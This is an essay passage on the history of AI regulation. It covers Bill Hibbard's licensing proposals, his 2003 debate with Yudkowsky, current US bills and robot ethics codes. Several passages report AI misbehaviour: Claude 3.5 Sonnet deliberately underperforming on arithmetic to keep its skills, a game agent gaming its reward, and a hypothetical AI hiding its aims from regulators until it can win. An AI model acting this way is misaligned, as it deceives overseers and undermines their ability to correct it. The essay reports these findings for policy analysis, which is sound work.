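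By December 2026 Congress had three major bills on advanced AI before it, two of which contain measures much like Hibbard's. Licences and inspections are standard tools for regulating dangerous products, so the resemblance does not show that he influenced the bills. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hibbard's licence would have applied earlier, during development.

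The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, is closer to Hibbard's proposal for embedded inspectors. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models.

These bills rely on evaluating models, whereas Hibbard's inspectors would have checked what the designers built a machine to value. His requirement is easier to check in one respect, because a designer has to write the reward into the training program, where an inspector can read it. But a network trained on a reward may learn to pursue something else that coincided with the reward during training. Reading the program would not reveal this, though testing the finished model might.

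The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim thinks this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Hibbard wanted no such limit and was content to let safe AIs design more intelligent successors and check one another's work, so his plan depends heavily on the first AI judged safe actually being safe.

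He was right that the public would have time to react. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and four years later none of the three bills had become law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

### Three wild cards

Hibbard listed three events that could upset his plan:

1. A new technology, such as quantum computing, lets anyone with $100 million make devices that perform 10³⁰ operations per second.
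2. A project such as Ben Goertzel's Novamente reaches human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second.
3. Saddam Hussein uses four truckloads of $100 bills to buy a million PlayStation 2s and hire brilliant AI designers, who work in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

The PlayStations are a good test of the chip rules. Each console could perform about 6 × 10⁹ operations per second, so a million of them would in theory reach 6 × 10¹⁵, six times N. But each console is far below N/M, so it would contain no check. In 2010 the US Air Force built a supercomputer from 1,760 PlayStation 3s that ran at about half of N.

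Something like the second event has partly happened. Training a leading model takes a very large cluster, but running it for one user doesn't. A model that uses 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to produce each word or piece of a word needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per piece. At 50 pieces per second, that is 10¹³ operations per second, or 1% of N.

Hibbard concluded that no plan could meet every contingency and that the strategy would have to adapt.

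### Open-source AI and transparency

Hibbard argued in *Open Source AI* (2008) that the designs of superhuman AI should be public. In his view, the people who design and pay for such a machine act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not, and secrecy would let them serve themselves instead. Publication would also let more people search for errors, including errors in any proof that the design was safe. Wei Dai later made much the same point about cryptography. Hibbard added that his own open-source software had attracted generous and helpful users, though he called this evidence anecdotal.

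One objection is that malicious or incompetent people could use the design too. Hibbard answered that benign and competent people would have to build AI first, and that their AIs would then stop the harmful ones. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear secrets, arguing that leaders have good reasons not to use nuclear weapons, whereas a small elite with a secret superintelligence could increase its power by using it.

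Open designs are compatible with Hibbard's 2003 rules as long as a dangerous AI needs a large computer, because anyone could read the design but only inspected centres could run it. This stops working when a company publishes a trained model, as Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have done, because users can skip the expensive training and run a copy on much smaller machines. Hibbard was writing about source code and designs, and his 2008 paper does not address the release of trained models.

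He took the objection more seriously in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016). He still thought the public had a right to know the purpose and means of every advanced AI system, citing Volkswagen's use of secret software to cheat on emissions tests. But he now called the worry about misuse "valid" and said the government must also try to detect and analyse all powerful AI systems, as it does with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

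*Preserving Human Freedom in the Information Age* (Hibbard, 2020) goes further, arguing that everyone should have access to the source code and design documents of any information equipment that affects them, with a possible exception for the military. Hibbard rejected third-party audits as a substitute because hidden information about AI would be so valuable that no auditor could be trusted with it. His objection applies to the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, both of which rely on independent verification organisations. Government evaluators would not depend on the company for fees, but they too would have information hidden from the public.

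Hibbard also worried about who would write the rules. In a March 2015 interview, Muehlhauser and Hibbard's *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he still thought it absurd to license automatic weapons while leaving AI above the human level unregulated. But he noted that the American banking law of 1933 was 37 pages long and its 2010 counterpart was 848, and he blamed the growth on regulated companies trying to lighten their burden. He expected AI companies to use many lawyers, assisted by AI, to do the same.

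In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. He objected to the bill's weakness, not its length, but a company circulating its own draft to lawmakers is the kind of influence Hibbard had feared. The best counterweight Hibbard could suggest was a public that understood the issue and defended its interests, as he thought it had done with car safety.

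## The 2003 dispute between Hibbard and the Singularity Institute

Hibbard wrote his draft rule during an argument that ran through May 2003 on two mailing lists, SL4 and another for AGI researchers. Yudkowsky and several others argued the Singularity Institute's side, and Hibbard later put many of the messages on his website.

### Why Yudkowsky opposed regulation

*Creating Friendly AI* set out the Institute's position in a section that Hibbard cited as 4.2.1 (6.2.1 in MIRI's later edition). Yudkowsky expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who he thought were also the most likely to get Friendliness right. He thought a committee, or Congress, would enforce whatever guidelines it found most plausible. Every compulsory feature suggested to him was supposed to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", which he thought appealed to people because they pictured an AI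 as a rebellious human. His design depended on an AI's ability to correct its own goals, which he thought lawmakers with that picture would see as a loophole.

Yudkowsky accepted that a review board that understood AI no better than the average researcher could do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. But he expected the board to do more harm by imposing its ideas on all the other projects. Suppose nine projects each have a 5% chance of disaster and a tenth has a 50% chance. The chance that all ten avoid disaster is about 32%. If a board makes everyone follow a mediocre design with a 20% chance of disaster, the chance that all ten avoid it falls to 11%. If the board can only stop projects, and it stops the worst one, the chance rises to 63%. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger against a board that prescribes designs than against one that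 can only refuse permission.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a law could require Friendliness in a form a court could verify. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a nanotechnology replicator encrypts its instructions, as the Foresight Guidelines recommended. But Yudkowsky compared a Friendliness law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which divides a program into largely independent parts. Such a law could make a programmer who didn't understand modularity write code that looked modular but probably wasn't. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge a project for themselves.

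### Hibbard's critique and Yudkowsky's reply

Hibbard posted his critique on 9 May, a month after Congressman Sherman questioned witnesses about superhuman AI. The SL4 discussion of that hearing had already convinced him that people working towards the singularity might see regulation as interference and resist it. He called the Institute's neglect of politics "a fundamental error" and wrote that history showed the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions.

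Hibbard's technical criticisms were also partly political. He objected that the Institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, which would let a corporation choose definitions that suited it. The full definition of Friendliness also required an AI to separate what all humans share from what varies between them, which Hibbard thought only a superintelligence could do. Until then, the programmers would choose what the AI learned to value, and he expected most of them to work for a rich organisation.

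Yudkowsky answered the next day, in a message that Hibbard kept. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that "the problem is people doing it by accident". He argued that a company that told its AI to maximise profit would get an AI that did something nobody had intended, not one that served the company, because the hard part was specifying any goal reliably. He described people who fought over an AI's values as fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

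He added that anyone who did know how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it a fair set that represented all of humanity. He found it hard to believe that someone who understood morality so deeply would use that understanding for something "so small and mean" as profit or conquest. This is the weakest step in the argument, because people skilled at building minds are not necessarily generous and may work for employers with other aims.

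His strongest point was that he couldn't write rules simple enough for a researcher to follow safely without really understanding intelligence. He could imagine such rules, but he thought writing them might be impossible. Any guidelines he could write would protect only researchers who understood enough to have written them themselves. He expected to have trouble teaching his method even to people who wanted to learn it, and saw no chance of enforcing it on people who opposed it.

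If that is true, rules cannot make a project safe when its team doesn't know how to build a safe AI. But a government might still be able to stop a reckless team by taking away its computers, and that power becomes more useful the harder safety is to achieve. MIRI eventually reached a similar conclusion and supported a treaty.

### The six assumptions

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's politics depended on a mistaken picture of AI. He listed six assumptions behind it and said he disagreed with all of them:

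1. AIs are just powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.
2. An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone has much the same theory of how to build one.
3. There is no rapid self-improvement, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. AIs enter society a little at a time, as everyone's technology improves at about the same rate.
4. Anyone can make an AI that does anything. Giving it a morality is an easy problem with reliable solutions that people can understand.
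5. Government workers can look at a design and tell what its morality does and whether it is safe.
6. Officials can understand some of the design choices that matter to society, and society's interests conflict with the builders' over those choices. This conflict matters more than the builders' greater competence.

Hibbard replied on 11 May that he had never said "short-term" or claimed that building safe AI was easy. He didn't recognise the third assumption and asked, "Where did this come from?" He defended versions of the other three. He argued that algorithms mattered as well as computers, but that nobody had kept an important algorithm secret for long, least of all from powerful organisations. He said that government workers already regulated nuclear reactors. He also argued that an AI that sought profit might make its owners powerful at everyone else's expense, and that one that sought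 military victory might kill a lot of people.

The reactor comparison is only partly convincing. Nuclear inspectors could rely on established physics and decades of operating experience, whereas in 2003 nobody had built the kind of machine Hibbard wanted inspected. The comparison better supports his further point that Americans had stopped building new nuclear plants because they doubted the plants were safe, since the public can refuse a technology without knowing how to make it safe.

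### How much depended on takeoff speed

Durant Schoon, who took the Institute's side, wrote to Hibbard on 14 May that people might be unable to control a rapid rise in an AI's intelligence. He argued that "no regulatory guidelines will be able to help us" at that point, so the AI would have to maintain its own morality. Hibbard answered two days later that an AI can only judge values using other values. He said somebody had to choose the first ones, and if the Institute left them vague, powerful people would exploit this.

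On 23 May Ben Goertzel proposed that the main disagreement was about takeoff. Those who expected a radical insight to set off a hard takeoff saw little use for government, while regulation and careful peer review might be relevant in a soft takeoff. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find reassuring.

Hibbard accepted that timing mattered but expected a long gap between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. He argued that a superintelligent machine might need more experience than people do, since higher animals generally take longer to mature than lower ones. He also doubted that anyone could hide the first intelligent machines for long in a country with as many whistle-blowers as the United States.

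Hibbard then answered other members' objections. One was that officials could not understand AI designs. He replied that designers would have to satisfy the regulators, and that if some clever designers refused to cooperate, others just as clever would agree. He expected outlaw projects to lose time because they had to hide. One member worried that such a project might use AI to make grey goo. Hibbard replied that nanotechnology or engineered microbes might destroy the world even without AI, and that regulating AI would increase this danger less than it reduced others. As for countries without regulation, he hoped that democracies, being richer, would create a safe singularity first, in a race much like the Institute's but run by a government.

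Goertzel's explanation covers only part of the dispute. Yudkowsky's point about rulebooks would also hold in a soft takeoff, because an AI can have the wrong goals however slowly it grows. A soft takeoff gives people more time to notice the mistake, but only if the AI behaves badly while it is still weak. The two sides next disagreed about whether it would.

### The challenge to name one regulation

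Yudkowsky told Hibbard that every supporter of AI regulation had so far failed the challenge to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe singularity if the government tried to enforce it.

Challenging someone to write out the regulation they propose is useful because calling for "regulation" is easy and an unwritten proposal is hard to criticise. But the challenge favours whoever makes it. Regulators usually need years of consultation and revision to arrive at a workable rule, so an amateur's failure to produce one in three days proves little. Hibbard made a similar point when he posted his draft, which required large learning machines to start with human happiness as their only value. He wrote that his case for regulation rested on the danger of not regulating, and that professionals would have to improve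 the details.

Yudkowsky replied on 29 May that the draft would be fatal, because the AI would try to produce whatever its happiness-recognising program counted as happiness. He said that either a drug he called "euphoride" or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces would satisfy the rule. Hibbard quoted the objection in his answer.

While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work as intended. Once it can manufacture things, it can get smiles far more easily by making mannequins. A quintillion (10¹⁸) of them would outnumber eight billion people by 125 million to one. Even if the program counted each mannequin as a thousandth as happy as a person, the mannequins would add 125,000 times as much to the total as people would. A clever AI would also wait until it was sure of winning, so the regulators would see nothing wrong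 until it was too late.

Hibbard answered that a machine concerned only with immediate signals would not be intelligent. An intelligent machine, he wrote, would predict the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that happiness comes from family, food, freedom and friends, and that drug addiction brings misery. He used himself as an example, saying that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but that it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

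The example doesn't answer the objection, because Hibbard cared about his wife as well as the sound, and the objection concerns what a machine would do if it had learned to care only about the sound. His better reply, in the same message, was that the objection would apply to any value defined by something a machine can observe, and that the Institute had avoided it only by leaving its own goal undefined.

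Yudkowsky added that if he were in the habit of trying to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design. If the design was invariably fatal, as he claimed, a ban that the government could enforce would improve everyone's chances, which comes close to answering his own challenge. Hibbard, who believed that all intelligence depends on learning from rewards, said such a ban would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence".

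### Smiley faces, 2006–2014

The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure and asked whether such an AI would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the assumptions contradictory because the AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley face from a human face.

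Yudkowsky had compared the smiley faces to a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that the US Army trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It seemed to work until someone noticed that all the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Hibbard protested that he had never proposed using a network like the Army's. Yudkowsky replied, in a message that Hibbard also kept, that a network the size of a galaxy could have made the same mistake, which was stupid only by comparison with what the programmers wanted. He wrote that an AI "*is* the code" and does not read it and hand it back if it finds an error.

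Hibbard's longest message in the exchange, dated 15 June, replied to a further argument from Yudkowsky, who distinguished telling two things apart from putting them in the right category. Yudkowsky argued that any computer can tell a smiley from a smile, because the images differ. He then imagined an AI trained with three smiles as positive examples and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars as negative ones, and later shown galaxies, tiny factories and smileys. One rule that fits all fifteen training examples counts the smileys as smiles, and another doesn't. The new pictures don't show which rule the programmers meant, and more computing power won't supply that information.

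Hibbard answered that people agree almost unanimously about what a human is, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to do so. In a 2004 paper, he had already replaced his fixed happiness detector with one that kept learning, guided by whether people agreed with its judgments. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, since the AI could make tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard repudiated the fixed detector but kept long-term human happiness as the basic value. Three years after the two argued over which design the law should protect, Yudkowsky had abandoned his own and could not immediately think of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except possibly one standard piece of statistics.

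The chapter appeared in 2008, and Yudkowsky made the point again that year. He argued that the main difficulty in Friendly AI was communication, because any set of examples leaves out most of what people mean by a word like "happiness".

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged a serious mistake, which he said his papers of 2004 and 2008 had repeated. The problem was that an AI rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem. He still rejected the smiley-face claim and called it "moot".

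The mistake Hibbard admitted is close to the problem raised by the drug objection of 2003. He answered at the time that drugs do not make people happy in the long term, but that reply fails if the AI can alter people so that their satisfaction lasts. He never accepted that an AI would mistake a mannequin for a person.

His later design was meant to remove the incentive. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) proposed that the AI should learn human values statistically and judge outcomes at one time by the values of people at another. An AI considering a drug that would make everyone content next year would judge that future by what people think of it now, before they take the drug. The title page lists MIRI as one of his two affiliations. In the preface, he also made a partial concession on enforcement, warning that safety constraints on competing AI systems "may be difficult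 to enforce".

### The quarrel over democracy

The most bitter part of the 2003 exchange was about who was fit to decide. In a message of 21 May, which Hibbard kept, Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. She told him "Your faith in them is touching", but said that the masses did not deserve it.

Yudkowsky was more careful but no more encouraging. On 29 May he wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy", in a passage that Hibbard also put online. He thought that democracy gave people an illusion of infallibility, and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He cited Hibbard's draft as an example. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that people would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute. Hibbard later wrote that the debate reminded him of arguing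 with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to serve humanity while holding ordinary people in contempt.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions. A vote cannot make a faulty design work, as Yudkowsky said, but a correct design doesn't give its inventors the right to impose it on everyone. Hibbard thought that people who respected humanity enough to want a safe singularity should also seek humanity's consent. Yudkowsky had written on 10 May that it would be as unfair for one civilisation to fix the values of the next billion years as for one person to do so, and that an AI should be capable of moral improvement. He wanted to build fairness into the AI, while Hibbard wanted people to have a say before anyone switched it on.

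The dispute continued after Yudkowsky published his next theory, Collective Volition, in 2004. In this theory, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and act on that. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard called it an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words, but complained that it still discounted politics before the singularity.

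In May 2006 Hibbard asked more bluntly, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, whether the Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and let it "take over the world before governments have time to react" (Hibbard 2006). If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce the Institute's design except through government?

Yudkowsky's earlier writings suggest that he intended to build a Friendly AI before anyone else did. He thought it would probably become a Sysop for the whole Solar System, though he left that decision to the AI. He had also told Hibbard that nobody could enforce Friendliness on an unwilling builder, so if the Institute had lost the race, its plan would have depended on the winner choosing to be careful.

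### The assumptions in 2026

Yudkowsky was right to reject the idea that AIs merely amplify their users' goals. AI isn't only a tool, although most people who use it in 2026 use it as one. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without being asked to, deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills.

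Hibbard was right about who would build the most powerful systems. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a profit-making arm in 2019, largely because it needed far more money for computing. Google bought DeepMind, Shane Legg's company, in 2014. Methods have also spread, as Hibbard expected. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and rival companies soon built on it. However, better methods get more ability from the same chips, so power is not proportional to computing.

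AI has so far entered society gradually, with several companies close together at the front, which looks more like a soft takeoff than a hard one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR rated tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. It found that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is fast but not a sudden jump. Yudkowsky's forecast was about what happens once AI can redesign itself well, so a gradual start does not refute it.

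Nobody has found an easy way to give an AI a chosen morality, and even simpler goals have gone wrong in the way Yudkowsky feared. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its reward was the game's score, so instead of finishing the race it circled and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it still scored about 20% more than human players on average. Today's chatbots can easily explain why Hibbard did not want a galaxy of smiley faces, so he was right that a capable AI would understand this, but an AI can understand what people want and still pursue something else.

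METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) is about whether outsiders can judge an AI safe. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

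METR's staff are specialists, and ordinary government inspectors would probably do no better, so Yudkowsky had good reason for his doubts about certifying an AI as safe. But he assumed that builders would know more about safety than their inspectors, and in this case the reviewers found the builder's own report inadequate. That might have been enough to refuse a licence under Hibbard's scheme, which requires designers to convince the inspectors.

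Some choices AI builders make are also easy for officials to understand and for voters to dispute. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that if such choices existed he might write them off as "ordinary politics", because he was worried about AI that could rapidly improve itself. Hibbard expected the same companies and governments to own that AI.

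## Robot ethics codes from governments and research bodies, 2004–2011

Between 2004 and 2011, officials and research funders in Asia and Europe wrote several codes for robots that could do jobs such as helping an old person out of bed. Hibbard and Yudkowsky were debating the dangers of far more powerful machines in the same period. The codes dealt mostly with accidents, privacy and honest design, but their drafters disagreed about whether rules should govern how a robot behaves or how people build and use it, which also matters for more powerful AI.

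### Why governments wanted codes

Japan's population was ageing fast and its birth rate had dropped sharply. According to NISTEP, the Japanese government's science-policy institute, people increasingly wanted household robots that could help care for older people and watch the house while the owner was out. Some also hoped that robots would create new industries.

South Korea's government was especially interested in the robot industry. Ju's (주, 2011) study of robot safety, *지능형 로봇에 대한 안전관리 발전방안*, quoted an official forecast that the world robot market would grow from $8.1 billion in 2007 to $100 billion in 2018, or about 26% a year. Reuters reported in *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007) that the government was spending $80 million a year on robot research and had predicted that every family would have a domestic robot by 2020.

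Sales on that scale would depend on trust. Industrial robots killed 11 people in South Korea between 2002 and 2009, according to Ju. In all eight accidents Ju described, the victim had entered the robot's working area, usually to check or fix something. A household robot has to share a room with children and frail people, so it can't be fenced off like a factory robot.

The European roboticist Veruggio (2006) wrote in the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* that nuclear physics, bioengineering and computer science had faced their ethical problems only under pressure from dramatic events or public concern. He wanted roboticists to address theirs earlier.

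### The Fukuoka declaration and the European roadmap

An international robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, issued the World Robot Declaration on 25 February 2004. Its three expectations, which Veruggio reprinted, were that next-generation robots would be partners that coexist with humans, help them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. These are predictions, so it is hard to see how a manufacturer could violate them.

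In 2005 the European Robotics Research Network (EURON) funded a project led by Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist whose School of Robotics had organised the first symposium on "roboethics" in 2004. The organisers picked participants for their earlier work on the subject, their interest in applied ethics and their openness to other cultures. They asked each participant to prepare a major contribution on their own specialty and to discuss topics outside it. The group met in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006, and more than 50 people contributed to the resulting roadmap.

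The roadmap divides robotics into eight areas, including humanoids, surgery, weapons and toys, and lists the benefits, problems and recommendations for each. It was not binding. Veruggio wrote that it could not be a declaration of principles because the participants were not an official committee entitled to write one.

The contributors looked only ten years ahead. They thought it premature to discuss robots with consciousness, free will or emotions, so they did not examine whether robots should have rights. They concentrated on the people who design, make and use robots, and set aside the question of what morals to give the robots themselves.

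Yet the roadmap predicts on its first page that in this century humanity will live alongside robots as "the first alien intelligence" it has ever met. The ten-year limit kept the work close to machines the contributors knew something about, but it left out the event they thought would cause many of the problems. The limit was also at odds with their recommendation to follow the precautionary principle, which means acting against a threat of harm before science has fully established the cause.

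The roadmap also lists ten organisations working on related questions, including the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and the World Transhumanist Association, which Nick Bostrom had co-founded. It does not list the Singularity Institute.

### Japan's safety guidelines

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issued voluntary safety guidelines for next-generation robots in July 2007. They applied ordinary machine safety principles to robots that work near people. Under the guidelines, manufacturers should look for hazards, remove them through design where possible, add protective devices against the rest, and warn users about any that remain.

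Ju reported that Japan was also trying to get its work on service robots into international standards. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, in 2014. South Korea had been writing similar national standards since 2006, including one on the shape of service robots, meant to prevent sharp edges from cutting people and gaps from trapping them.

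### South Korea's draft charter

In March 2007 South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced a Robot Ethics Charter. The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* called it possibly the first government-backed ethical code for robots. The ministry told BBC News (2007) that it expected robots to "develop strong intelligence in the near future".

The BBC reported that the charter had five drafters, including futurists and a science fiction writer. By May, Reuters was reporting twelve, including doctors and psychologists. The government planned to publish the charter online in June and print it in elementary school textbooks. One student told Reuters that restrictions written before anyone had built advanced robots would slow the technology down, while another thought a charter would reassure people who had seen too many films about the end of the world.

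The draft had seven chapters, which Ju summarised as follows:

1. The goal is a human-centred ethics that lets humans and robots live and prosper together.
2. Humans and robots must uphold the dignity of each other's life, as well as the ethics of information and engineering.
3. Humans must always make good decisions when they build and use robots.
4. A robot is a friend, helper and companion that obeys human commands, and it must not injure humans.
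5. Manufacturers must build robots that protect human dignity, and are responsible for recycling robots and protecting information.
6. Users must respect robots as friends, and must not illegally modify or misuse them.
7. National and local governments must take effective measures to put the charter into practice.

Reuters had expected the charter to follow the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction stories in the 1940s. The first law forbids a robot from injuring a human or, by doing nothing, letting a human come to harm. The second requires it to obey humans unless that would break the first law. The third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

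Chapter 4 resembles Asimov's first two laws, but it omits the duty to rescue people and doesn't specify which rule takes priority when they conflict. If an owner orders a robot to hold down a violent burglar, for example, the robot must both obey and avoid injuring the burglar. The third law is missing, although chapter 6 requires users not to mistreat the robot.

Kim, one of the drafters, told AFP (2007) that the charter was meant to help humans and robots coexist, "not to restrict the development of robotics". Its other aims were to keep humans in control, prevent illegal use, protect the data robots collect and make each robot traceable. Military robots would need separate rules.

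The *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) gave the charter a legal basis. The government "may" enact the charter under Article 18, and its five-year plans for the robot industry must cover how to put it into practice. The law also provides for robot investment companies and for "robotlands" with exhibition halls. Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor, had already argued in *Minding the machines* that the Korean plan had little to do with machine intelligence and that more traditional motives lay behind it.

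The South Korean Act defines the charter as a code of conduct for "persons involved in the development, manufacture, and use of intelligent robots", which excludes a chapter on what robots must do. The Act therefore moved the duties from robots to people two years before the British principles did.

The government then postponed the charter. At a workshop in Seoul in 2008, participants asked whether a robot is a machine or a new species, and how the charter would fit with other rules and with different religions, among other questions. They concluded that research and public agreement had to come first. Veruggio had expected this, writing in *Model behaviour* in 2007 that a charter should contain answers, but researchers in roboethics were still working out the questions.

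The government appears never to have adopted the charter or required anyone to follow it. The charter was still pending when Ju wrote in 2011, and Hwang and Park (2020) listed it as a draft in *The Threat of AI and Our Response*. A 2024 decree provides for a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee, according to KLRI (2024), an institute that publishes Korean laws in English. Article 18 was still in the law KLRI published in October 2025.

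### The British principles

In September 2010 two British research councils, which fund university work in engineering and in the humanities, held a workshop on robotics. The participants came from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. Fourteen of them, including the AI researcher Margaret Boden and the roboticist Alan Winfield, wrote five rules that went online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, later published them in a journal:

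1. Nobody should design a robot mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible. They should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure they are safe and secure.
4. Nobody should design a robot to deceive vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that it is a machine.
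5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Boden and colleagues found the fourth rule the hardest to word. They thought a robot toy might comfort someone who could not look after a pet, so they did not want to forbid the illusion. But once the owner was attached to the toy, the manufacturer could claim that it had needs and charge the family for meeting them.

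The group deleted a phrase that would have let manufacturers give robots the means of "self-defence", such as electric shocks for thieves. This made the rule stricter than existing law, under which legality would have depended on whether the owner had a reasonable excuse. For the fifth rule, the group noted that Britain keeps a register of who is responsible for each car but not for each dog, and preferred the car model. A searchable online licence could name the robot's maker and owner. Accident victims could have used this register to find out whom to sue, but it would not have compensated them as Karnow's registry would have.

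Seven further messages were for roboticists. They should take public concerns seriously, or the public might stop believing them, as the authors thought had happened to scientists working on genetically modified food. They should contact journalists who published mistakes, and get help in thinking about open-source software, which might put robots in the hands of amateur hackers. Calo's case for open robots, published in the same year as the principles, raised a similar problem.

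The principles were not intended as hard-and-fast laws. The research councils could have required anyone they funded to follow them, as the American NIH had done with its rules on recombinant DNA, but the document contains no such requirement.

| Code | Who wrote it | Whom it addressed | What it asked for | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Robot Declaration (2004) | International robot fair in Fukuoka | Nobody in particular | Nothing specific; it predicted helpful robots | None |
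| EURON roadmap (2006) | More than 50 contributors, led by Veruggio | Designers, manufacturers and users | Debate and further study of listed problems | None |
| Japanese safety guidelines (2007) | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Mainly manufacturers | Finding and reducing physical hazards | Voluntary |
| South Korean draft charter (2007) | Task force for the Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy | Robots, manufacturers, users and governments | Obedient, harmless robots and responsible people | None; still a draft in 2020 |
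| British principles (2011) | Fourteen participants in a research councils' workshop | Designers, sellers and users | Safety, honesty, privacy and a traceable responsible person | None |

### Rules for robots or rules for people

Boden and colleagues gave three reasons for rejecting Asimov's laws. First, the laws don't work in practice, because a robot cannot know all the ways a human might come to harm and cannot reliably obey instructions that confuse even people. Second, Asimov's own stories show robots and people finding loopholes. Hibbard had made the same objection. Third, and most important in the group's view, the laws treat robots as if they were people, whereas real laws apply to the humans who design and use robots.

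The Korean ministry wanted rules about robots because it expected them to be intelligent soon. A designer cannot give instructions for every situation a learning robot will meet, so the robot needs some standard of its own. The Kurzweil Library's *Robot Code of Ethics to Prevent Android Abuse, Protect Humans* (2007) reported that the charter would include guidelines on ethical standards to be programmed into robots.

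Ju described how South Korea's standards agency could turn Asimov's laws into engineering requirements. For the first law, a robot should avoid collisions, move slowly enough to be safe and have no sharp edges. For the second, its emergency stop should override everything else. For the third, it should survive a fall and keep out unauthorised users. Manufacturers can meet these requirements and inspectors can test them, and nothing in the British principles rules them out. Boden and colleagues also wanted designers to make sure that robots' actions comply with human laws.

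The difference matters most after something goes wrong. A court can fine a manufacturer but has no useful sanction against a robot that violated chapter 4, so the British position is clearly better on this point. Its claim that one or more humans will always be morally, as well as legally, responsible is less convincing. The British text accepts that robots may learn, and that users may make them do things their designers did not foresee. Matthias found a responsibility gap in such cases, which a register of names does not close.

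Asimov later added a "zeroth" law, which put humanity above any individual human. Ju warned that this could justify harming people for the good of a nation, especially with military or security robots. The problem would be much worse in a superintelligence that decided for itself what humanity needed.

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic returned to the idea of rules addressed to machines, in a form Asimov might have recognised. In their method, "Constitutional AI", a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, then trains on the results. The company remains responsible for the model, so the method is compatible with the British view of who must answer for a machine.

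### Machines beyond human control

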